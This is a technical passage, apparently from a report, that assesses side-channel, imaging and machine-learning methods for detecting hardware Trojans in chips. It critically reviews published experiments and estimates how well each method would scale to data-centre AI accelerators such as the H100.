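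A designer can make the measurement easier by building instruments into the chip, but an auditor cannot add them to a finished chip. One type described by Mukherjee and colleagues has a resolution of about 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Lamech and Plusquellic's *Trojan detection based on delay variations measured using a high-precision, low-overhead embedded test structure* reports a trial of another, REBEL, in a floating-point unit, the kind of arithmetic circuit that accelerators contain in large numbers. REBEL adds about 10% to the design, according to Mukherjee and colleagues.

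To measure electromagnetic emissions, the auditor holds a small magnetic probe just above the chip. Changing currents in the chip induce a voltage in the probe, and a motorised stage can move the probe across the surface to map the emissions. This requires no electrical contact and can show where an anomaly is. In the first electromagnetic Trojan test that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, a Trojan at the corner of an FPGA was easier to detect than one at the centre because the corner was closer to a power line. Thummala and colleagues preferred to measure power because electromagnetic readings depend on exactly where the probe is placed, which makes them harder to repeat outside a laboratory.

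### Comparing the Trojan's signal with the spread among clean chips

Finding a Trojan this way depends on the ratio between its effect and the normal spread of the measurement:

z = Δ / σ

Δ is the amount the Trojan adds, and σ is the standard deviation among clean chips, or how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose that a Trojan adds 0.1% to a chip's total power and that clean chips have a standard deviation of 3%. The Trojan then raises the chip's reading by 0.1 / 3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. If the readings follow a bell curve and the auditor flags every chip more than three standard deviations above the average, the false-alarm rate is about 0.14% and the detection rate is about 0.15%, so the test is almost useless for telling tampered chips from clean ones.

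Repeating the measurement barely helps. The spread has two sources, process variation and measurement noise, and only the noise shrinks when the auditor averages n readings from the same chip:

σ² = σ²(process) + σ²(noise) / n

If measurement noise and variation between chips each contribute 3%, the total spread is 4.2% for one reading, 3.01% for the average of a hundred and 3.00% for the average of ten thousand. Averaging more readings reduces the noise but doesn't remove differences between chips, such as one leaking slightly more current than its neighbours.

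Averaging over different chips does reduce process variation, because random differences between chips cancel out while a Trojan present in all of them adds the same amount to each. UNM describes a method by Ismari and colleagues that uses this effect for path delays. In the power example, an auditor with 10,000 suspect chips and 10,000 clean ones could compare the two averages, and the Trojan would stand out by about 2.4 standard deviations. But few auditors could obtain 10,000 clean chips, and chips from another foundry or production run would probably differ by more than 0.1% even without tampering. The method also fails if the attacker altered only a few chips.

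### Power fingerprints

A better approach is to use the whole pattern of a chip's power consumption over time instead of the total. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, introduced this idea, which most later work builds on. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a few chips and record their power consumption while they process a fixed set of inputs.
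2. Delayer those chips and compare each layer with the original masks, to confirm that the chips are clean. The measurements have to come first because this step destroys the chips.
3. Calculate a fingerprint, which consists of the average recording and the typical ways in which clean chips depart from it.
4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and test whether any of them departs from the average in a way that process variation does not explain.

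The third step works because process variation tends to follow a few patterns. A chip with slightly leaky transistors, for example, draws more power throughout the recording. Suppose each recording has only two readings, and three clean chips give 100 and 50, 103 and 51.5, and 97 and 48.5. The chips differ by up to 6%, but the second reading is always half the first. If a suspect chip gives 100 and 51, both readings are within the normal range, but the second is more than half the first.

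For a real recording with thousands of readings, a technique called the Karhunen–Loève expansion finds the main patterns. It treats the recording as a vector x, with one entry per reading, and the average of the clean chips as a vector μ. It then finds the directions e1, e2 and so on in which the clean chips vary most. The auditor subtracts the part of the suspect chip's deviation that lies along the first k directions:

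r = (x − μ) − [(x − μ)·e1] e1 − … − [(x − μ)·ek] ek

If the remainder r is much larger than it is for clean chips, the auditor treats the chip as suspect. The method fails if the Trojan's effect lies along one of the directions the auditor removes, as it would if the Trojan raised power by the same percentage throughout. The number of reference chips limits how many directions of variation the auditor can identify, and ten chips can define at most nine.

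Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated AES and RSA encryption circuits. According to UNM, they modelled process variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%, and used Trojans with triggers that count clock cycles or compare values. UNM says the Trojans ranged from 10% to 0.01% of the circuit's size. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) gives a range of 1.4% to 0.01%, perhaps because it describes only the RSA circuits. Agrawal and colleagues report that they could detect Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit.

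Among later researchers, Mukherjee and colleagues object that the work relied mainly on simulation and was not very effective against small Trojans once it accounted for process variation. Jin and Makris consider the method useful when the Trojan is relatively large and process variation is relatively low. The simulations also left out measurement noise, on the grounds that averaging would remove it.

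Even the favourable result is not very reassuring for AI chips, because one ten-thousandth of an H100's 80 billion transistors is eight million, far more than an attacker needs. Agrawal and colleagues warned that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design chips differently.

### Path-delay fingerprints

Jin and Makris measured individual paths through the chip. One extra gate can be a noticeable part of a path with only a few dozen gates, whereas a four-gate Trojan hardly affects the power consumption of a circuit with thousands.

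They simulated a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard, with an area equivalent to 3,147 simple gates. To imitate process variation, they randomly changed the gates' delays by up to 7.5% and generated 990 clean chips. They also generated 800 tampered ones, 200 for each of four Trojans. Standard software produced 163 test patterns, and the circuit has 64 outputs, so each chip yielded 163 × 64 = 10,432 delays.

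Checking every delay separately would produce many false alarms. On an average clean chip, about 14 of 10,432 independent readings would exceed a threshold of three standard deviations. Jin and Makris therefore grouped the delays by output and reduced each group to three numbers that captured its main variation, so each chip became a point in each of 64 three-dimensional spaces. In each space, they drew the smallest convex surface that enclosed all the clean chips. They flagged any chip that fell far outside this surface in at least one space.

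Three of the Trojans were comparators, each with an area of four gates, or 0.13% of the circuit. One was near the input, one in the middle and one near the output. Each cut a wire and inserted a gate into the path, and the method detected all 600 chips that contained one of them. The fourth Trojan was a counter six times as large, at 0.76% of the circuit, but it only tapped a wire to read its signal. The method detected just 36% of the chips that contained it. For path delay, how a Trojan connects to the circuit therefore matters more than its size, and an attacker who only wants to copy data out of the chip can tap a wire, which is harder to detect.

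The 100% figure is probably too high for real chips. Jin and Makris used all 990 clean chips to draw the boundaries and kept none for testing, so there is no false-alarm rate. Each simulated chip also had its own set of gate speeds, so gates of the same type on one chip apparently sped up or slowed down together. On a real chip, neighbouring gates also differ from each other at random. The procedure also requires the auditor to reverse-engineer the reference chips to confirm that they are clean, which would be very expensive for hundreds of accelerators.

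An added gate also causes less delay in a modern chip. The DES circuit ran at up to 180 MHz, with a clock period of about 5,600 picoseconds. A current accelerator runs at roughly 1.8 GHz, with a period of about 560 picoseconds, and an added gate may take only a few picoseconds, which could be too little for the 25-picosecond instrument to detect.

### Tests on fabricated chips

Aarestad and colleagues (2010) ran one of the more careful experiments on real chips. According to UNM's description, they used 45 chips that IBM had made with 65-nanometre technology. Each chip contained an array of 4,000 small cells, and the researchers could make any cell draw extra current, as a Trojan would. They simultaneously measured the steady current through four power connections around the array.

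Measuring in four places helps distinguish a Trojan from process variation, because a chip that is leaky from process variation draws more current through all four connections, while a Trojan draws most of its current through the nearest one. The researchers plotted each pair of currents, making six graphs, and fitted a line to the readings from clean chips on each. They counted a Trojan as detected if its reading fell more than three standard deviations from the line on at least one graph.

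The researchers tried nine Trojan locations and ten levels of current on every chip, taking 4,050 readings with a Trojan present. The Trojan currents ranged from 8 to 62 microamperes. At first, differences in electrical resistance, both within the chips and in their connections to the power supply, made the comparison less precise. The researchers detected more of the Trojans after they measured and corrected for these differences, using calibration circuits they had built under each power connection.

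The experiment shows that local measurements can overcome some real process variation, but its conditions made detection easier. The array covered about 0.2 square millimetres, while an H100 die covers 814. The designers had added the calibration circuits and kept the four power connections separate. A packaged accelerator has thousands of power connections, but the package joins them into a few common supplies, so an auditor can't measure them individually. With 45 clean chips, the researchers also couldn't have measured a false-alarm rate much below 2%.

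In a later study summarised by Mukherjee and colleagues, Wilcox and colleagues set the limits with 30 reference chips and tested 12 others as controls. Separating the two groups is better practice, but 12 controls are very few for a buyer who wants to screen thousands of accelerators.

Many experiments avoid process variation by comparing a clean and a tampered version on the same physical chip. Thummala and colleagues emulated Trojans in software, loading normal and altered firmware onto their microcontroller and recording 2,000 traces of each. Their changes included an extra calculation when the first byte of the data had a certain value, a delay loop after each encryption, and a flipped bit in every encrypted output, which an ordinary functional test would catch anyway. They also added a hidden command that the test never ran, and they did not expect to detect it. Unused code adds no activity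 to the recording, but an unused circuit still leaks current, so their results do not establish how well the method finds hardware Trojans.

Thummala and colleagues propose power measurement as a screening step between functional tests and laboratory examination, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 5%. At that rate, 1,000 to 5,000 accelerators from an untampered fleet of 100,000 would go to the laboratory.

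Researchers also rely heavily on encryption circuits. For example, *An AI-Enabled Side Channel Power Analysis Based Hardware Trojan Detection Method* (Puspa, Enan and colleagues, 2024) analysed public power recordings from an AES circuit with twelve Trojans, looking for features that distinguish triggered Trojans from normal operation. An AES circuit is small and performs the same steps every time. An auditor of AI chips would have neither advantage, and would need to find Trojans that had not been triggered.

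### Activating one region at a time

The auditor can make a Trojan easier to detect by keeping most of the chip idle. The Trojan in the earlier example adds 0.1% to the chip's total power, a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. Suppose the auditor can run a workload that uses only the 1/500 of the chip containing the Trojan. That region normally draws 0.2% of the chip's full power, so the Trojan raises the region's power by 50%. Small regions vary more than whole chips because they have fewer gates to average out random differences. If the standard deviation for the region is 5%, the Trojan's 50% increase is ten standard deviations.

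An auditor can do something like this on part of an H100. Its arithmetic circuits form 132 active multiprocessors with four sections each, and a program can keep just one of those 528 sections busy. But the caches, memory controllers and external links serve the whole chip, so an auditor cannot isolate them this way.

The auditor also has to test every region, because nobody knows where the Trojan is. With 500 regions and a threshold of three standard deviations, about half of all clean chips would produce at least one false alarm. A threshold of five reduces this to about one clean chip in 7,000, and a signal of ten standard deviations would still exceed it easily.

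The figure of ten assumes that the whole Trojan lies in the active region and draws as much power as before, that the auditor's measurements are precise enough, and that the idle part of the chip adds no uncertainty. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because idle transistors leak. If the idle part still draws 20% of full power and varies by 3% between chips, that alone adds a spread of 0.6% of full power. The Trojan's 0.1% would then equal only 0.17 standard deviations.

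The auditor can remove this leakage by first measuring the same chip with every region idle and subtracting the result. This also removes the Trojan's own leakage, so the method works only if the Trojan switches when its neighbours do. The temperature must also stay nearly constant between the two measurements. On a 700-watt chip, the Trojan in the example draws 0.7 watts and idle leakage is 140 watts. If leakage rises by 1% per degree, a change of half a degree alters it by 0.7 watts, as much as the Trojan draws. To keep the error within 0.07 watts, the spread between clean regions, the auditor must hold the temperature to within a twentieth of a degree.

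A Trojan that adds 0.1% to an H100's power would also be very large, with about 80 million transistors if they used as much power on average as the others. A Trojan with 1,000 gates has perhaps 4,000 transistors. In a region with 160 million transistors, it would add 0.0025% to the region's power, which is 0.0005 standard deviations with the same 5% spread. To raise that to three standard deviations, the auditor would have to confine activity to about 27,000 transistors, or one three-millionth of the chip.

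### Obstacles on a large accelerator

An accelerator's power draw is hard to measure at the die because the current is so large. If the compute die draws 500 watts at 0.8 volts, the current is 625 amperes. A one-milliohm shunt resistor would drop 0.625 volts, most of the supply, and the chip would stop working. An auditor can more easily measure the higher-voltage input to the board, where the current is smaller. But the voltage regulators and capacitors between that point and the die smooth out the rapid changes that a power fingerprint depends on. The regulators also waste an amount of power that differs from board to board.

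Accelerators constantly adjust their clock frequency and voltage to stay within power and temperature limits. Dynamic power rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so a 0.05% voltage error changes dynamic power by 0.1%, as much as the Trojan in the example. An auditor may be able to lock the clock frequency with the maker's software, but the firmware usually sets the voltage, often differently for each chip.

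Clean accelerators also differ by design. The full H100 layout has 144 multiprocessors, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 active so that it can use dies with a few defects. The inactive ones are in different places on different dies, which complicates comparing the same region across chips.

Stacked memory gives off heat and draws power that varies with the amount of traffic, and a measurement at the board's input includes that power. The auditor can choose calculations that fit in the compute die's own storage, but the memory must still refresh its contents regularly. An electromagnetic probe could measure the compute die separately if it could get close enough, but a heat sink or liquid-cooled plate covers the package during normal operation. Without cooling, the chip would overheat within seconds at full load.

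GPUs emit signals that eavesdroppers can use. *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026), a study of emissions from network cards, cites research on such attacks, including a 2022 study that used a magnetic side channel to spy on neural networks. But an auditor has to find a slight difference between two chips running the same workload, while an eavesdropper only has to distinguish one workload from another.

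The maker controls the most useful access. It can operate the scan chains, set exact voltages, sweep the clock, and probe individual power connections before packaging. An outside auditor would need the maker's cooperation for most path-delay tests and for any attempt to activate only a few thousand gates. Routine changes may also require new reference measurements, since Thummala and colleagues note that new firmware, clock settings or voltages can alter a chip's power pattern.

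No published study appears to have tested whether power, delay or electromagnetic measurements can find hardware Trojans in a data-centre accelerator. The closest is *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which tested two Nvidia GPUs, including the Tesla V100, an older data-centre model. The researchers used counters inside the GPU to record events such as executed instructions and memory accesses, and compared them with records from trusted runs. The method detected four kinds of attack, including buffer overflows (in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it), at rates of up to 100% and with false-alarm rates as low as zero under controlled conditions.

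Almusaddar and colleagues note that earlier comparisons with a trusted reference mostly used simple processors or small embedded systems, running programs that behaved the same way each time. Some of those studies reported power and electromagnetic signals less than a thousandth as strong as the noise. If that ratio compares signal power with noise power, averaging about a thousand recordings would reduce the noise to about the level of the signal, but only if the recordings line up. On a GPU, thousands of threads (small streams of instructions) run at once, and the hardware schedules them differently from run to run, so the recordings shift and stretch in time.

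To cope with this, the researchers divided each program into short segments with recognisable markers at the boundaries and checked each segment separately. An auditor could use the same technique to align power recordings. ShadowScope cannot show that a GPU is genuine, because it reads the GPU's own counters and assumes nobody has tampered with them.

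## Side-channel methods for dormant circuits and for chips without a reference

Comparing a chip's power or delay with that of a clean chip may not work, because a dormant Trojan barely changes the supply current and a Trojan in the foundry's masks may leave no clean chip to compare with.

Researchers try to detect dormant circuits with measurements that respond to a circuit's presence rather than to the current it draws. When they have no reference chip, they look for a reference in the suspect chips themselves. Most methods address only one of these two problems.

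### Backscattering

A logic gate connects its output wire to either the supply or ground through transistors whose resistances differ slightly, so the gate's impedance (its opposition to an alternating current) changes whenever its output does. If an auditor aims a steady radio wave at the chip, these changes alter the reflected wave. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, took the idea from radio-frequency identification tags, which send data by changing how strongly they reflect a reader's signal.

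They demonstrated the effect on an FPGA programmed with a ring of flip-flops that toggled at 900 kHz. They transmitted at 3.031 GHz, and the reflection contained extra signals 900 kHz above and below that frequency. When they raised the toggling rate to 1.2 MHz, the extra signals moved to 1.2 MHz on either side.

In a working circuit, most switching follows the clock, so the extra signals appear at multiples of the clock frequency. Their relative strengths depend on when the gates switch within each cycle. A dormant Trojan's trigger still switches a little, which changes those relative strengths. The reflection is easier to measure than the chip's own emissions because a gate draws only a brief burst of current when it switches, while its new impedance lasts for the rest of the cycle. The auditor can also increase the transmitter's power or choose a frequency free of interference.

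Nguyen and colleagues trained their detector on one board and tested it on nine others. It found the dormant Trojan in every measurement of a tampered circuit and raised no false alarms. One of the Trojans waits for a particular 128-bit input and then drains the battery. According to Zajic (2020), one of the researchers, it took up about 1.7% of an AES encryption circuit, and they added it without moving any of the original circuit. This matters because recompiling an FPGA design can rearrange the whole circuit, and a detector might then respond to the rearrangement instead of the Trojan. With only nine test boards, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% of boards at 95% confidence.

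Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), who propose a rival method in *Trojan Awakener*, argue that backscattering lacks the resolution to find small changes and cannot detect dormant Trojans reliably without many false alarms. The results from Nguyen's group contradict the claim about false alarms, at least for the circuits the group tested. The results partly support the claim about small changes, because detection depended largely on the trigger's size.

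The 2019 experiment needed a clean board for training. Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*. They loaded 100 FPGA boards at random with a clean or a tampered design, measured the ratios between the clock multiples for each board, and used a program to group boards with similar ratios. The program sorted every board correctly for nine dormant Trojans in three benchmark circuits, and also when the researchers shrank the trigger to 0.19% of the original circuit. According to *New side-channel and techniques for hardware trojan detection*, most earlier techniques ignored manufacturing variation or used very few benchmarks, so testing on 100 boards is an improvement.

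Sorting doesn't reveal which group is clean, so the auditor opens and images one chip from each group and applies the result to the whole group. If the attacker altered only some production batches, the auditor opens perhaps two chips instead of a hundred. If the attacker altered every chip, all the chips fall into one group, and opening any of them exposes the Trojan. If the Trojan is too small to separate the tampered chips from the clean ones, the auditor may open a clean chip and pass them all.

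An accelerator would be harder to sort. Clean H100s have different multiprocessors switched off, so they might form groups of their own. The metal cooling plate over the package reflects radio waves, so the auditor would have to remove it. A faster clock also spreads the signal over a wider range of frequencies. The first ten multiples of a 50 MHz clock, like the one on the demonstration board, lie within 500 MHz of the transmitted frequency, but at 1.8 GHz they extend 18 GHz from it. Running the chip slowly, if the auditor could, would narrow that range and make it easier to do without the plate, because a slow chip needs less cooling.

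### Impedance of the power network

An auditor can also measure impedance through the supply, without a radio link. The board's regulators and capacitors, the package and the wiring on the die form a network that delivers power to the transistors. The auditor sends a sine wave into this network, measures how much of it comes back, and repeats this at many frequencies. If the network has impedance Z and the instrument has impedance Z0, usually 50 ohms, the reflected share of the voltage is

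Γ = (Z − Z0) / (Z + Z0)

At low frequencies the result depends mostly on large components on the board, and at higher frequencies on the package and then the die. An added circuit has capacitance and leakage even if none of its gates switches, so it should shift the curve. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) cites a 2023 paper, *Silicon Echoes*, that applies this kind of frequency-selective analysis to Trojans and other tampering.

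Such a shift would be hard to measure in an accelerator's power network because the network's impedance is so low. If a die draws 625 amperes at 0.8 volts and tolerates a 5% dip, the impedance must stay below 0.04 / 625 ohms, or about 0.06 milliohms. At that limit, the network would reflect all but about three millionths of the voltage sent by a 50-ohm instrument. Engineers measure such low impedances with separate connections for injecting and sensing the signal, but a Trojan would also add very little capacitance. If every transistor contributed equally to the die's capacitance, 4,000 extra ones on an H100 would change it by one part in 20 million. A component soldered to the board should be much easier to find this way.

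### Laser logic state imaging

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a near-infrared laser can reach the transistors through the back of a chip. Engineers use this to locate faults. In laser logic state imaging, they stop the clock and make the supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a fixed frequency. This changes the number of charge carriers in each transistor, which changes how much light it reflects. The size of the change depends on whether the transistor is on or off. They scan the laser across the chip and keep only the part of the reflection that varies at the chosen frequency, which gives them a picture of the chip's logic states. The transistors don't have to switch during the scan, so a dormant circuit shows up as well as an active one.

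Krachenfels and colleagues tried this on three FPGAs, two made with 28-nanometre technology and one with 20-nanometre. They photographed each chip with one configuration, loaded another, and subtracted the second image from the first. They could see changes to the route of a single signal and to a single lookup table, the small memory that an FPGA uses in place of logic gates. On one FPGA they also loaded two benchmark Trojans, one with six added gates and one with a 15-state counter. Both Trojans showed up clearly, while two images of the clean design showed no clear difference.

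These demonstrations cover particular examples and give no detection or false-alarm rate. An FPGA also makes the comparison easier, because the researchers can load clean and tampered designs onto identical silicon. They argue that an auditor could compare the image of an ordinary chip with the designer's layout file instead of a clean chip, but they did not test this. A change confined to the metal wiring might not alter the reflection. Jin and Sullivan's Trojan, which switches off its own power while dormant, would also be hard to detect because the varying supply might not reach the disconnected gates, although the transistor that disconnects them should still be visible.

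The method leaves the die intact but requires changes to the board. For two of the FPGAs, the researchers replaced the voltage regulator with their own. On all three boards, they removed the larger capacitors, which would have smoothed out the variation in voltage. They cooled the third chip in a household freezer and then removed its lid with a knife.

Their light beam was about 1 micrometre wide. An H100 averages about 98 transistors per square micrometre, so the beam would cover roughly 77 at once. A special lens can narrow the focus to 250 nanometres, which would cover about five, but a finer focus makes scanning slower. The researchers spent at least 2.1 milliseconds on each pixel. At that rate, scanning an H100's 814 square millimetres with 250-nanometre pixels would take about ten months. An auditor could scan only selected regions, but would need a reason to choose them. The auditor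 would also need the maker's help to stop the clock in the same cycle each time, with the same data in the chip.

### Comparing a chip with itself

If a Trojan activates during a test, the chip's behavior changes, so earlier recordings of the same chip can serve as the reference. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, recorded an FPGA's electromagnetic emissions during runs of about 1,000 encryptions. A neural network designed for images reduced each recording to a list of features, and a statistical model tested whether the recordings formed one cluster or two. They formed one cluster for the clean circuit and two for each of four Trojans, although the clusters overlapped for two of the Trojans.

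The decision rule is less sensitive than these results suggest. The program flags a chip as suspicious only if at least 20% of the recordings look abnormal, but Tahghigh and Salmani expect a triggered Trojan to be active in only 2% to 5% of them, so the program would miss it. In the case closest to this threshold, the Trojan was active in about 106 of 1,000 encryptions, but the program assigned 21% of the recordings to the abnormal cluster. About half of that cluster must therefore have come from encryptions in which the Trojan was inactive. If the program had separated the recordings more accurately, the abnormal share would have fallen below 20% and the chip would have passed.

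Comparison over time also fails if the Trojan never activates or is always active. It needs a workload that looks the same throughout, because a GPU moving from one kind of calculation to another would produce several clusters even without a Trojan.

An accelerator can also be compared with itself in another way, because it contains many copies of the same circuit. The auditor can run one small program on each of an H100's 132 active multiprocessors in turn and compare each reading with the average of the other 131. If a chip is leakier than its neighbours on the wafer, all its multiprocessors are affected and the difference cancels out, leaving only the variation within the die. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1%, a Trojan that adds 5% to one multiprocessor's power would stand out, but a Trojan with 1,000 gates would add only about a thousandth of a percent.

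As when testing one region at a time, the auditor would need a threshold stricter than three standard deviations to avoid frequent false alarms. A bigger weakness is that designers draw a multiprocessor once and copy it, so a Trojan in the original drawing would be in every copy and the copies would match. The comparison also can't check parts that exist only once, such as the link to the host, where an attacker who wants to steal data might prefer to put a Trojan.

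### On-chip sensors

A designer can put the measuring instrument next to the circuit, where package and board don't blur the signal. The simplest instrument is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverting gates. The signal can never settle, so it circulates at a frequency of

f = 1 / (2 × N × t)

where N is the number of gates and t is the delay of each. With 101 gates of 5 picoseconds each, the ring oscillates at about 990 MHz. If a Trojan nearby draws current, the local voltage drops and the ring slows down. Counting oscillations for a millisecond gives about 990,000, so one count corresponds to roughly a millionth of the frequency. Temperature and process variation shift the frequency by far more than that.

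Sensors alone therefore don't remove the need for a reference. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes comparing the oscillators' frequencies with those of a clean chip. Testers can instead compare readings across many dies from the same production lot, a method that *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) mentions among earlier work. This can expose a few altered dies, but not a Trojan present in every die.

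A computer model can also substitute for a clean chip. Design software predicts the delay of each path, but a real chip never matches the prediction exactly. *LASCA* (2020) describes a program that learns to correct these predictions using path delays measured on the chips. A path that is still slower than the corrected prediction is suspect. The auditor doesn't need a clean chip, but does need to have the design files and trust them.

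In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, Meyers (2026) used voltage sensors on FPGAs running neural networks to detect hardware faults and unusual inputs, neither of which is a Trojan. He also reconstructed private images and audio from the same kind of voltage readings, so a chipmaker that gave auditors access to such sensors would have to prevent other users from reading them. The foundry that makes the chip also makes its sensors and could alter both.

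### Reference-free electromagnetic spectra

Some Trojans have no trigger and leak data all the time. In *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) tried to detect such a Trojan in an AES circuit, using 500 electromagnetic recordings, some made with the Trojan and some without. They cut each recording into short windows and calculated which frequencies each window contained, then repeated this with longer windows. For each window length, they mapped which frequencies stayed steady from run to run and counted how many overlapping bell curves were needed to describe the map.

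The number of curves should vary with window length in a clean circuit, because the circuit goes through different phases that show up at different lengths. A Trojan that transmits constantly should look much the same at every length. In the experiment, the number did vary more without the Trojan. With the Trojan, it was lower and settled at about three for medium windows.

A follow-up, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026), tested two Trojans on an Artix-7 FPGA. One was a data-leaking Trojan of the same design as before, and the other was a ring oscillator of 101 gates. This time the data-leaking Trojan needed more curves than the clean circuit, and the number stayed close to the permitted maximum of ten at every window length. The number for the ring oscillator fell as the windows grew longer.

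Essentially the same Trojan lowered the count in one paper and raised it in the other. Both papers treat a steady count as the warning sign, but neither gives a threshold, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The researchers could tell which pattern was abnormal because they had also measured the clean circuit. An auditor who has only the suspect chip could not know how much the count should vary in a clean version.

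### Detectors trained on power recordings

Two other 2026 studies apply machine learning to a public collection of power recordings from encryption circuits on a Sakura-G test board. The Trojans in these circuits come from Trust-Hub, a library that researchers share. Senevirathne and Rezaei's system, PATCH-FFT, converts each recording into a spectrum of 1,251 frequencies and divides the spectrum into 79 patches. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learns which patterns across the patches indicate a Trojan.

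Senevirathne and colleagues instead train a network on clean recordings to predict each power reading from the previous 50. The network, a neural controlled differential equation, has a hidden state h that changes continuously as the power changes:

h(t) = h(t0) + ∫ f(h(s)) dX(s), from s = t0 to t

X is a smooth curve through the readings, and training adjusts the function f. If the average squared error of the predictions exceeds a threshold, the program reports a Trojan. The researchers set the threshold using labelled recordings from clean and tampered circuits.

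| Method | Device | Trojans | Recordings | Result | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison over time | Artix-7 FPGA | 4, all fired during the test | About 1,000 per run | All 4 flagged | No alarm on one clean circuit |
| Electromagnetic spectra | FPGA | 1, always on | 500 | Trend only | Not reported |
| Follow-up on spectra | Artix-7 FPGA | 2, always on | 500 plaintexts | Trends only | Not reported |
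| PATCH-FFT | Spartan-6 FPGA | 8 | About 10,000 per state | 89.56% accuracy dormant, 92.31% active | Not reported |
| Neural controlled differential equations | FPGA on a Sakura-G board | 6 | 10,000 per state | 55.7% to 92.2% accuracy "dormant", 92.4% to 100% active | Not reported |

PATCH-FFT's accuracy on dormant Trojans ranged from 77.3% to 100%. Accuracy reflects both missed Trojans and false alarms. If the two errors were equally common at 77.3%, the program would flag nearly a quarter of clean recordings. Taking more recordings wouldn't correct errors that come from the chip itself.

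It is also unclear what the dormant figure measures. Senevirathne and Rezaei say the recordings labelled "Trojan-disabled" come from a circuit with a dormant Trojan, and they list the Trojan-free recordings separately. Yet their program labels a clean result "TrojanDisabled". If the two labels mean the same thing, the program learned to distinguish two states of a tampered circuit rather than a tampered circuit from a clean one.

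The "dormant" results for the differential-equation method come from clean recordings with added random noise, not from dormant Trojans. The researchers tested whether the program detected the noise. Accuracy was 55.7% with noise at 1% of the peak reading and 80.2% at 3%. Random noise is unpredictable, so it raises the error of any predictor. A real Trojan follows the clock and the data, and a program might predict it more or less accurately than noise. Testing on the collection's recordings of inactive Trojans would have been more direct.

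PATCH-FFT's training and test recordings came from the same physical chip. The researchers mixed all the recordings for each Trojan and set aside 20% for testing, so the program was never tested on a chip it had not seen. They imitated process variation by rescaling the test recordings and adding noise, and accuracy on dormant Trojans fell from 89.56% to 80.42% at the highest setting. But the program normalises every recording, which cancels the rescaling, so this mainly tested the program against noise again. A different chip could have a differently shaped spectrum, and that difference would appear in every recording. PATCH-FFT reports one board and the differential-equation paper reports two for the same collection, but even two would be too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for new chips.

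PATCH-FFT was also trained and tested on the same Trojans, with a separate model for each of the eight. Senevirathne and Rezaei leave testing one Trojan's model on another to future work. To use the method, an auditor would have to know which Trojan to look for and have a chip that contains it. The published accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the method would detect a Trojan that nobody has seen. The differential-equation method is closer to what an auditor needs because its predictor learns only from clean recordings, but it still needs known Trojans to set the threshold.

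### How small the tested circuits are

The AES circuit in the power recordings uses 9,707 lookup tables. If each table is equivalent to ten four-transistor gates, the circuit is equivalent to about 400,000 transistors, and an H100 has 200,000 times as many.

The Trojans in the differential-equation study occupy between 0.29% and 4.46% of the circuit around them. In the AES circuit, 0.29% is about 28 lookup tables, or some 1,100 transistors by the same estimate. A Trojan of 1,100 transistors would be one part in 70 million of an H100, while 0.29% of an H100 is about 230 million transistors. Even the smallest trigger in the backscattering experiments, at 0.19%, would be about 150 million transistors on an H100.

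Keeping most of the chip idle would help, but only as far as the maker's controls allow. Chip size matters less for laser imaging, because the beam covers only a few transistors at a time. A larger chip takes longer to scan, but the Trojan's signal doesn't get weaker.

### Checking what runs on a GPU

ShadowScope, a system by Almusaddar and colleagues, checks the software running on a GPU, not the chip itself. It compares the GPU's event counts with those from trusted runs and reports an attack only after four mismatches in a row. For each test program, the researchers collected 100 reference runs, 100 other normal runs and 100 runs under attack.

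| Attack | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate for one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a program by overflowing its memory | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipping part of a neural network | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Flipping bits in memory by repeated access | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | 100% | 4% | 12% |

These attacks change what the GPU does, often drastically. When the attacker skipped one of the eight steps in a small image-recognition network, a whole block of activity disappeared from the record. With a dormant Trojan, the GPU executes the same instructions and reads the same memory as a clean chip, so the counts match however precise the counters are. Process variation doesn't interfere with ShadowScope, because a leaky transistor doesn't change how many instructions the GPU executes.

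Measuring a real GPU was still difficult. The program with a 25% false-alarm rate ran so briefly that the counters gave fewer than 20 readings for each of its steps. Nvidia's software also restricts which events a user can count together, and reading the counters slows the program. When the researchers ran other work on the GPU at the same time, the average similarity between normal runs fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.90. Operators often disable the counters because spies can use them too.

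Almusaddar and colleagues therefore designed a version with a checking circuit inside the GPU. In simulation, it slowed programs by an average of 4.6%. The simulated GPU had 15 multiprocessors, compared with 80 in the V100 they had tested and 132 in an H100. An auditor couldn't add the circuit to a finished chip and would have to trust whoever made the chip.

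## Opening and imaging a sample of chips

A Trojan that functional tests and side-channel measurements both miss still takes up space on the die, so an auditor with a good enough microscope can compare its gates with the layout file. This is the argument for treating imaging as the only conclusive test. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) make a narrower argument in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They argue that testing gives only limited assurance against a Trojan with a rare trigger, while inspecting the logic cells can find altered cells whatever the trigger is. They recommend functional and power tests as a complement to imaging, not a substitute.

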